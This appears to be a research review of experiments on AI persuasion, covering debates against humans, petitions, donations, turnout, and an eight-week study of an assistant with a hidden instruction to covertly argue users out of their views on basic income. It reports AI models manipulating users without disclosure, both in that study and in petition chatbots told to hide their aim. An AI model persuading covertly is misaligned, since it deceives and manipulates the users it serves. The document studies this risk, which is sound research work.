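An advertisement cannot answer questions, so a model that persuades better than an advertisement may not persuade better than a person in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a custom-built website to pair each participant live with either a human persuader or an AI, without telling them which. The concealment probably matters little, since Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

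Otherwise the set-up was the standard one, with ten British policy positions and typed conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI served as the AI persuader, all instructed to rely on information. Those instructions may have made the OpenAI models less persuasive, if they respond to them as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did. The results are average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100, so they are not comparable with the percentages of people in the previous table.

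The first study included three groups of human persuaders:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 members of the public who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- **Selected laypeople** came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to continue, and 87 took part.
- **Elite debaters** were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by vote, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively, and spent an average of eight paid hours on research.

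The selected laypeople and the debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging more than £8, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The third study added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour, competed for the same prizes and had a week to prepare. Half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

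| Persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead | 95 percent interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |

Selecting good persuaders removed about a third of the AI's lead over ordinary people, and the debaters' training and preparation removed a little more. The canvassers did no better than the tournament's best amateurs. They may have learned to persuade mostly by speaking to people, in which case a typed conversation gave them little chance to use that skill.

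The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, because an average could hide a few exceptional individuals. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those studies. With only 8 to 25 conversations per person, however, these estimates are uncertain, and the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of the person's group. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, whereas chance alone would produce about 16 if humans and AI were equally persuasive. The results show no sign that anyone was more persuasive than the AI, but they are weak evidence about any one person.

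The AI's lead was largest among participants who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI still led, but by a much smaller margin of 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

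### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second study, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by working on both sides. First, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims.

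The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own study, not with the AI's average across all three studies. Coaching may not have caused the change, because the debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved.

The researchers then handicapped the AI. In the first study, debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. For some participants, the researchers now delayed the AI's replies and told it to write shorter ones. Models follow word limits only loosely, so each model received a new target every day:

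**target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)**

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 50 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, its target for the second half is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 40 words. With this method, the AI's messages averaged 55 words, after a delay of 92 seconds.

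Under these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the same study, the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

The most likely explanation is that the AI won by saying more in the time available, not by better judging what would move people. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and reported a similar drop in how much they learned, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. Checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, which fits the earlier evidence on information density. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, they cannot tell how much each contributed.

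The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters only about 5, in fewer turns, yet the two were equally persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more persuasive on average. When the researchers compared humans and AI at the same number of claims across all conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) includes zero.

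### Why earlier research found no difference

Until 2025, the evidence suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

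That average covers very different comparisons. Depending on the study, the human side was a written health message, a live debating partner or a campaign video. The researchers estimated that 76 percent of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

Nearly half the participants came from the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, which always used videos as the human comparison. One of those experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The model and the advertisements increased the share of supporters almost equally, but the advertisements had a slightly larger effect on the five-point scale.

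*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the change since then to newer models and to live conversation. Both explanations are plausible. Seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, and Hackenburg and colleagues later found conversation more persuasive than a message from the same model.

The meta-analysis offers little support for either explanation. Neither the format nor the model made a significant difference when considered alone. Format made a large difference only in a calculation that used five estimated differences to explain twelve results. That calculation also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the calculation may be fitting chance variation in the data.

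The amount of text the AI writes has also grown. In the 2025 advertising experiment, the chatbot had instructions to listen, show understanding and build rapport, and it wrote about 281 words in a typical conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote more than that in an average reply. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the AI wrote at least 614 words per conversation.

Some of the reversal may therefore come from letting models write at length, especially since the newer models lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to be brief. The American team changed the model and its instructions at the same time, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

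### Text, strangers and no opponent

Typing slows human experts down, and the rules of the British experiments slowed them further by barring them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of good arguments could send far more. People also speak several times faster than they type, at perhaps 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds that a debater took to write 54 words, the same person could say more than 200. The experiments did not include spoken conversation. If volume is the AI's main advantage, much of that advantage could disappear in speech, unless the AI's claims are also easier to take in by ear.

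The listeners were paid volunteers, and 4,055 of them took part in 16,088 conversations, so many had practice at being persuaded. The researchers found the same AI lead when they looked only at people's first sessions. They did not test persuaders whom the listener already knew. People trust a friend or a family doctor in a way they don't trust a debater or a chatbot, so the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the listener knows.

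All ten positions concerned British policy. The AI led on every one, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, so a lucky choice of issue probably doesn't explain the result. But the lead may be smaller for opinions about well-known politicians, which chatbots have had more trouble changing. The American results also varied with the issue and the side argued. Claude's effect was more than four times as large when it argued for lower college fees as when it argued against them, although different people heard each side.

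Nobody contradicted the AI except the person it was trying to persuade. In a real campaign, the other side replies, and voters may hear both arguments within a day. Debaters trained to expose the weak points in an opponent's case had no chance to do so here, and one false statistic among 37 claims could badly damage the AI's case if somebody pointed it out. If both campaigns used equally good models, their effects might largely cancel out. The AI's average lead over humans who spoke to different listeners cannot predict the result when an AI faces a human opponent or another AI.

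Who should count as an "expert" is also open to dispute. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes an ordinary professional from the best humans at a task, such as a great diplomat in a negotiation. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional when persuasion includes relationship-building, deception and mass persuasion as well as argument. Linch is right to object that the experiments are narrow, but the lower rating rests largely on how little AI persuasion is visible in public life, which could reflect limited access to audiences as easily as limited skill.

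Developers also replace models faster than researchers can test them. The American team ran its second experiment in early November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later that month. One remedy is to include an old model in each new round for comparison. Both American experiments included Grok 4, and its effect in favour of lower college fees was about 19 points each time. Claude's lead over Grok 4 on that question grew from 3.6 points with Sonnet 4 to 12.3 with Sonnet 4.5. The second experiment tested this argument only on people who initially disagreed, so the two leads are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the newer Claude was considerably more persuasive.

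## Measuring whether people act

Rating a statement from 0 to 100 takes a participant almost no effort, so even a large shift in opinion doesn't show whether anyone would act on it. Researchers test this by giving people a chance to act, usually in one of four ways, and recording who does.

| Act | What it costs the participant | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a real petition | A minute or so, a name and email address, and later emails from the organisers | The form appears straight after the conversation, when signing is easiest |
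| Giving away a bonus | Part of a small sum, often £1 | People may be more generous with money they have just received than with their savings |
| Repetitive clicking to raise money | Time and boredom | It measures patience as well as commitment |
| Voting | Time, and often a trip to a polling station | Effects are so small that most experiments cannot detect them |

Participants' politeness is a smaller problem here than for opinion ratings, because someone who signs a petition only to please a researcher has still added a name to it. But it is hard to predict what the same person would do outside a paid survey, with no researcher to please.

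Turnout is the best-documented political action. American voter files list who voted, though not whom they voted for, so researchers can check turnout without asking people. Asking is cheaper, but some nonvoters will say they voted.

### The petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026, collecting 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Electoral Reform Society and Save the Children.

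Participants first rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it. The researchers then randomly assigned about a fifth of them to a control conversation on a neutral topic such as recycling. The rest talked with a model instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated their support again and could sign the petition, which meant entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive updates and pressing a button. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

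| Act | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points (8 pence) | not measured |
| Clicks, each worth 3 pence to the organisation, up to 100 | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking result is no longer statistically significant if a petition about child poverty is excluded. The effects on signing were fairly consistent across petitions and models.

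Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, some of which used face-to-face canvassers. The AI's effects were comparable to those in the earlier experiments and often larger. But the earlier experiments took place in widely different settings, so the comparison doesn't establish that AI is better than human canvassers at collecting signatures.

The control group never discussed the petition, so the AI's measured effect includes any effect of simply spending seven minutes on the subject and then being asked to sign. A third group that read a short written appeal would have shown how much the AI itself contributed, but neither experiment had one.

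The second experiment compared eight strategies. One gave people facts about the issue, and another gave them evidence of what a single person's action achieves. A third stirred empathy and outrage, a fourth asked people to imagine regretting inaction, and a fifth described them as people who act on their values. In "implementation intentions", the model helped people plan when, where and how they would act. In "commitment escalation", it led them from shared values through small promises to a pledge. In the last, the model received descriptions of the other seven and chose among them.

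This combined strategy worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Planning raised it by 21.2, commitment escalation by 20.6, and facts about the issue by only 16.2. Since even the weakest strategy had two thirds of the strongest one's effect, most of the effect probably comes from something all the strategies shared, such as the conversation about the cause and the request itself.

Better strategies explain only part of the increase between the two experiments. Both experiments included the instruction to give facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. Newer models may be better at getting signatures, but the second experiment also replaced two of the petitions, partly to include issues that the public considered more important.

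### Opinion change did not predict signing

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. If so, evaluators might not need to measure action separately. The researchers compared 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and eight in the second (one for each strategy). They estimated each version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing.

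The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. A correlation of 1 would mean the effects rose and fell together perfectly, while unrelated effects would have a correlation of about 0.

So few versions give only a rough estimate. The usual 95 percent interval for a correlation *r* between *n* pairs of numbers comes from this formula:

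**arctanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)**

Converted back to correlations, the intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. These results are good evidence against a close match between the two rankings but are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

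Noise further weakens the case for "no correlation". Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so its estimated effect on signing could be off by up to 5 points either way. Such random errors shrink the measured correlation towards zero even when the true effects are related.

The results for factual instructions are more convincing because they are based on much larger groups. In the first experiment, telling the model to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. The effects on signing were almost identical, at about 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

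Participants' reports fit this pattern. Versions that they said had taught them more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. All four come from the same small sets of versions, but a correlation near 0.9 is clear even with eight data points.

A chatbot can also get signatures while hardly changing opinions. The strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points.

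The likely reason is that the conversations changed behaviour mostly among prior supporters (defined as people whose initial agreement was above 5 on a seven-point scale) and opinions mostly among everyone else. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the difference. The comparison was exploratory, so another team needs to repeat it.

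Whether people act therefore depends heavily on the opinions they already hold, even if changing those opinions has no great effect. A campaign that wants signatures would do better to find people who already agree than to argue with those who don't. An evaluator who tests only people who disagree, as some of the attitude experiments did, would miss most of the people a chatbot could mobilize.

Attitudes and actions can move in opposite directions. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment with 14,000 American voters before the 2022 midterm elections. A message about how both parties oversee the voting process raised trust in elections by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote. The experiment did not involve AI,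 but a researcher who measured only trust would have judged the message a success.

### Raising money against professional fundraisers

In the final study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers compared an AI with professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from AppcoUK, the firm that had supplied canvassers for the opinion experiments. It had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, for the same pay and prizes as before.

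Each participant had a typed conversation with a canvasser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with a neutral control chatbot. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Claude had instructions to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's effect was therefore more than three times as large, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence (95 percent interval 11.3 to 18.1). The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the 14.7-pence difference stayed the same, Claude's effect would be about 11 times the canvassers' at the low end of that range and 2.3 times at the high end.

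Claude persuaded a larger share of people to donate than the canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each. The first comparison is sound, but the second could be biased because different kinds of people may have chosen to donate in each group.

Typing probably handicapped the canvassers, as it had in the opinion experiments. The gifts were also much smaller than in their normal work, where AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of about £36. Someone who gives away part of an unexpected £1 might refuse to give £36 to a charity, whoever asks. The study shows that an AI can beat professionals at getting small gifts in a text chat, which is a narrower skill than fundraising.

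Facts worked in the donation study, where Claude explained what a donation would do, but the petition strategy that came last used facts about the issue, such as the scale of a problem. People who already care about child poverty may have little use for more evidence that it exists, but still want to know whether their money would help. The researchers did not try other instructions in the donation study, so they cannot tell how much the choice of instructions mattered.

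Participants' ratings do little to show which mechanisms mattered. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, and the gap was widest for help with planning to act, even though Claude had been instructed to use a different strategy. The ratings may mostly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect of the earlier conversation with either Claude or a canvasser. The charity keeps the first donation, but a campaign that needs people to keep giving, or to act at a later date, would probably have to contact them again.

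### Turnout

No published randomised trial appears to have used official records to test whether talking with a language model makes people more likely to vote. The most similar experiments relied on what people said about their own voting, or used older chatbots.

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) describes an experiment with 1,463 Californians around the November 2024 election. Half could question a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide, and the other half read the guide itself. Of the 901 people in the turnout analysis, those with the chatbot were 0.7 percentage points less likely to report voting on their assigned ballot measure and 2.3 points less likely to report voting for president, but neither difference is statistically significant.

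These results do not rule out a useful effect. The interval for the ballot measure runs from about −5 to +4 points, which includes the effects that canvassers usually achieve. In the control group, 93 percent reported voting for president, which left little room for an increase. The chatbot was designed to answer questions, and one that urged people to vote might have had a larger effect.

Official records do exist for a simpler technology, the political chatbot Resistbot, which predates today's language models. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, tested its reminders. Messages giving polling place locations and hours raised turnout among Resistbot's users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Experiments in 2018 found smaller increases. These users had already chosen to use a political service, so a chatbot would probably raise turnout less among people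 who had not.

Decades of experiments with human campaigners suggest how large an effect is realistic. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American field experiments, separating general elections in even years, when voters choose the House of Representatives, from all others, such as primaries and local elections. Mobilization methods had smaller effects in the even-year general elections, when more people vote anyway and several campaigns may contact the same person.

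| Method | Major elections | Other elections | Effect per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing at the door | 3.05 points | 4.58 points | reached |
| Calls by volunteers | 2.28 points | 3.62 points | reached |
| Calls by paid staff | 0.74 points | 1.66 points | reached |
| Letters that apply social pressure | 1.38 points | 2.45 points | targeted |
| Other letters | 0.28 points | 0.46 points | targeted |
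| Texts from a sender with no prior relationship | 0.22 points | 0.58 points | targeted |

The last column matters because canvassers usually reach only 25 to 30 percent of the people they target, so 3.05 points per person reached becomes about 0.8 or 0.9 points per person targeted. Researchers can't observe who reads texts and letters, so they have to average those effects over everyone they targeted. Many of the canvassing and telephone experiments are old, and both methods may work less well today.

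According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026), Haenschen and colleagues ran a larger texting trial with the nonprofit Vote.org during the 2018 midterms. It included about 7.1 million people, and the texts raised turnout by a similar amount, 0.25 percentage points. Messages that only told people to vote early led them to vote sooner but did not raise turnout, so a campaign that tracked only early votes would have mistaken those messages for a success.

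These effects are tiny compared with the 13 to 20 points for petitions, but the comparison is unfair to the campaigners. Participants in the petition experiments could sign immediately on the same screen, while voters have to remember, find time and often travel. Many of the people willing to vote would also have done so anyway. There is no sound way to convert an effect on signing into an effect on turnout.

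A trial could settle the matter, but it would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

**15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here *p* is the usual turnout and *d* is the effect, both as fractions. If half the people would vote anyway, detecting an effect of 0.25 percentage points takes about 630,000 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 3 points takes about 4,400.

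Campaigns already have the means to run such a trial. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes 2026 midterm campaigns whose chatbots could hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. A partner at the supplier Vector Political told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the firm had held over 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that year.

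Researchers could test this efficiently by waiting until a voter replies to the first text, then randomly assigning that person to an AI conversation or a one-line acknowledgement. Assigning people before the first text would dilute the effect, because most never reply. With 25,000 replies split evenly, researchers could detect a turnout difference of about 1.8 percentage points in the voter file after the election. That would be enough to tell whether a chatbot raises turnout as much as a canvasser who gets someone to open the door.

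### From a signature to a protest

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments involved acts that required relatively little of participants, and they recommend research on higher-stakes behaviour. Attending a protest, for example, can take a day, cost money and, in some countries, lead to arrest.

A conversation that motivated people equally to sign a petition and to join a protest would still have very different effects on the two, even if nobody's decision depended on anyone else's. Suppose motivation follows a bell curve and people act when theirs exceeds a threshold, which is higher for protesting. Without a conversation, 40 percent would sign and 1 percent would protest. A conversation that raises signing to 60 percent adds about half a standard deviation of motivation. The same increase would raise protest attendance from 1 to 3.4 percent, a gain of only 2.4 percentage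 points, compared with 20 for the petition, but enough to more than triple the crowd.

Most of this gain could fade before the protest. If only a tenth of the boost were left on the day, attendance would rise from 1 percent to about 1.15 percent. The effect in the donation study was undetectable after four and a half months, which gives some reason to expect such a decline, but motivation would have much less time to fade before a protest next weekend.

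Signing a petition and attending a protest probably don't depend on the same kind of motivation. A person may not have signed a petition because nobody asked, and a chatbot can fix that by asking. But neither a reminder nor a fact about the issue removes the fear of losing a job that keeps someone away from a protest. Signing could make people more willing to take a bigger step, because they come to see themselves as activists, or less willing, because they feel they have done their part.

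In the first petition experiment, the acts that required more money or effort changed less. Signing and redirecting charity money, which required almost none of either, each rose by more than 11 points, while people donated only 4.9 percent more of their bonus and made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100. But the models were told to win a signature, so the smaller effects may only mean that nobody had asked for the money or the clicks. When Claude did ask for money in the later study, donations rose by 21 percent of the bonus. The experiments cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of the money or effort required, because the two varied together.

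Researchers could give each participant a chatbot that asks for one of three acts, chosen at random. From easiest to hardest, these would be signing a petition, writing to a member of parliament, and attending a lawful public meeting two weeks later. For each act, a control group would receive the same invitation after a neutral chat. Organisers could count who came to the meeting, and comparing results across the three acts would show how quickly the chatbot's effect shrinks as the act becomes harder.

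## How often persuasion reaches people and what it adds up to

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to hold a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues instead paid people to use an everyday AI assistant and let them choose what to talk about. Their eight-week experiment is the most direct evidence of the effect of instructing an assistant to persuade when users can talk about other things, such as holiday plans.

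### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran it on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After these volunteers had used the assistant for about a month, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of those who were still active into three groups:

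- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Open persuasion (632 people).** These people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view throughout.

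Every participant could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up easily in talk about jobs or money. They tested the hidden instruction on real conversations from the first month and used another model to delete closing paragraphs where the argument looked forced.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income before and after a chat, which was about autumn for everyone outside the open-persuasion group. The researchers measured the covert effect by comparing the covert group's answers before the chat with those of the other two groups, which had not yet encountered any persuasion. They measured the open conversation's effect by comparing the open-persuasion group's answers after the chat with the control group's.

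| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined | 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant and could not have been detected from the last row alone. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the researchers found no significant effect in any week and no sign that one was building.

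The tenfold difference somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because its effect was measured before it could fade. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it when the covert effect turned out so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as effects did in the British experiments, where a little over a third remained after a month, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left, still four times the covert effect. Politeness could also have inflated the open result.

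### Were the messages too rare or too weak?

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the persuasive assistant with everyone assigned to an ordinary one, whether or not they heard the argument. If 1,000 people receive a persuasive assistant, but only 500 hear its argument and it moves them by 10 points on average, the intention-to-treat effect is 5 points.

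Comparing the 500 who heard the argument with the 500 who didn't would be a mistake. People who ask an assistant about wages and taxes probably differ from people who ask it for recipes, and their opinions might have changed differently anyway. Researchers can instead divide the intention-to-treat effect by the rise in exposure that the assignment caused:

**effect on those exposed = intention-to-treat effect ÷ rise in share exposed**

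In the example, dividing 5 by 0.5 gives the original 10 points. Statisticians call the result a complier effect, since it applies to the people who received the message only because they were assigned to.

Exposure in the real experiment was lower than Velez and colleagues had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then changed the site for all three groups, adding an economic news story to the daily digest and suggesting financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

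Some mentions contained no argument for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the 0.36 for the open conversation.

If the messages' rarity had been the only problem, the covert group would have shown about half of the open conversation's effect, or 0.18 standard deviations. The messages' weakness therefore reduced the result more than their rarity did. This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected only people who encountered an argument for the assigned side. If the more balanced mentions also shifted some people's opinions, the effect of encountering an argument was even smaller.

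The effect was most likely weak because the persuasion was brief. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, while the open chatbot wrote 212. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the complier effect was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. The researchers chose this group after the experiment and warn against reading its result as causal.

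The experiment provides weak evidence against the idea that repeating brief persuasion increases its effect. The researchers used conversations from the first month to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions shifted no more than the bottom third's. If the effect had risen in proportion to the number of conversations, it would have been about 0.05 standard deviations in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third, a gap too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

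A pilot study on the same platform suggests that persuasion can work even when it is hidden. For about a week in July, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Half of them unknowingly talked to a version that argued social media is good for mental health, and the other half talked to one that gave both sides. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks. A hidden instruction can therefore work reasonably well when the conversation is already about the subject, so it matters how often users raise politics themselves.

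### Whether users noticed

Participants in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried covert persuasion would risk driving customers away, and that arguing harder would make the attempt easier to detect.

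The evidence that persuasion would hurt a company's business is weaker than the evidence that people noticed it. Neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell measurably. But the researchers paid participants to keep using the assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many customers a real company would lose. In a separate test, the researchers had a model write openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received covert ones. A second model, trained to predict which answers users prefer, rated the covert reply higher in 67 percent of cases. This suggests that more forceful persuasion would probably make an assistant less pleasant to use.

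The researchers acknowledge that their study could overstate or understate the effect of persuasion in ordinary use. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues than on basic income, where opinions were easy to shift. The weekly payments and suggested topics also probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, the researchers only changed the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or steer its searches towards biased sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only weeks, while some people have used theirs for years.

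### How often people talk politics with chatbots

Companies and universities have begun to publish counts of political conversations. In late September 2026, Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a single week and published the results in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. For ChatGPT, the largest source is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which volunteers shared a year of their conversations. The table also includes the assistant that Velez and colleagues built.

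| Chatbot and period | Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, one week in September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Claude, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| | Elections or voting | more than 5% |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 to June 2026 | Politics, government or law | 7.8% |
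| Experimental assistant, August to September 2026 | The 2026 midterms | 0.7% |

The smallest figure is the least certain, because 0.01 percent of 250,000 is only about 25 conversations. The larger figures depend heavily on what counts as politics. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, freesystems used a narrower definition and found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, next to home furnishing in a ranking of 189 topics. In the ChatGPT data, 53 percent of the political conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where elections and voting made up only 4.8 percent of the political conversations and government services made up 18.7 percent.

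Election topics came up about ten times as often on Election Day as in the September sample, so an average taken in a quiet week can badly understate a chatbot's reach near an election. A smaller rise occurred around the spring primaries, when the political share of Claude conversations grew by about 20 percent in states that voted in May. Any persuasive effect also has little time to fade when someone asks a chatbot on the way to the polling station.

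The formula for the number of people affected requires a share of people, which can differ from the share of conversations that are political. The 65,689 adults in the Rutgers analysis had an average of about 52 conversations each, about four of them political, but 47 percent of the adults had at least one political conversation.

Survey estimates of election-related AI use vary widely depending on how the question is worded. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they were doing so. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that put election-related use of AI at 40 percent. An evaluator therefore faces a fivefold difference in estimated reach before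 considering persuasion.

People who ask about an election mostly get information. In the narrower analysis of Claude, 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In the last days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races to enter preset questions in their own accounts. Two other AI models rated the answers for political slant and flagged an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

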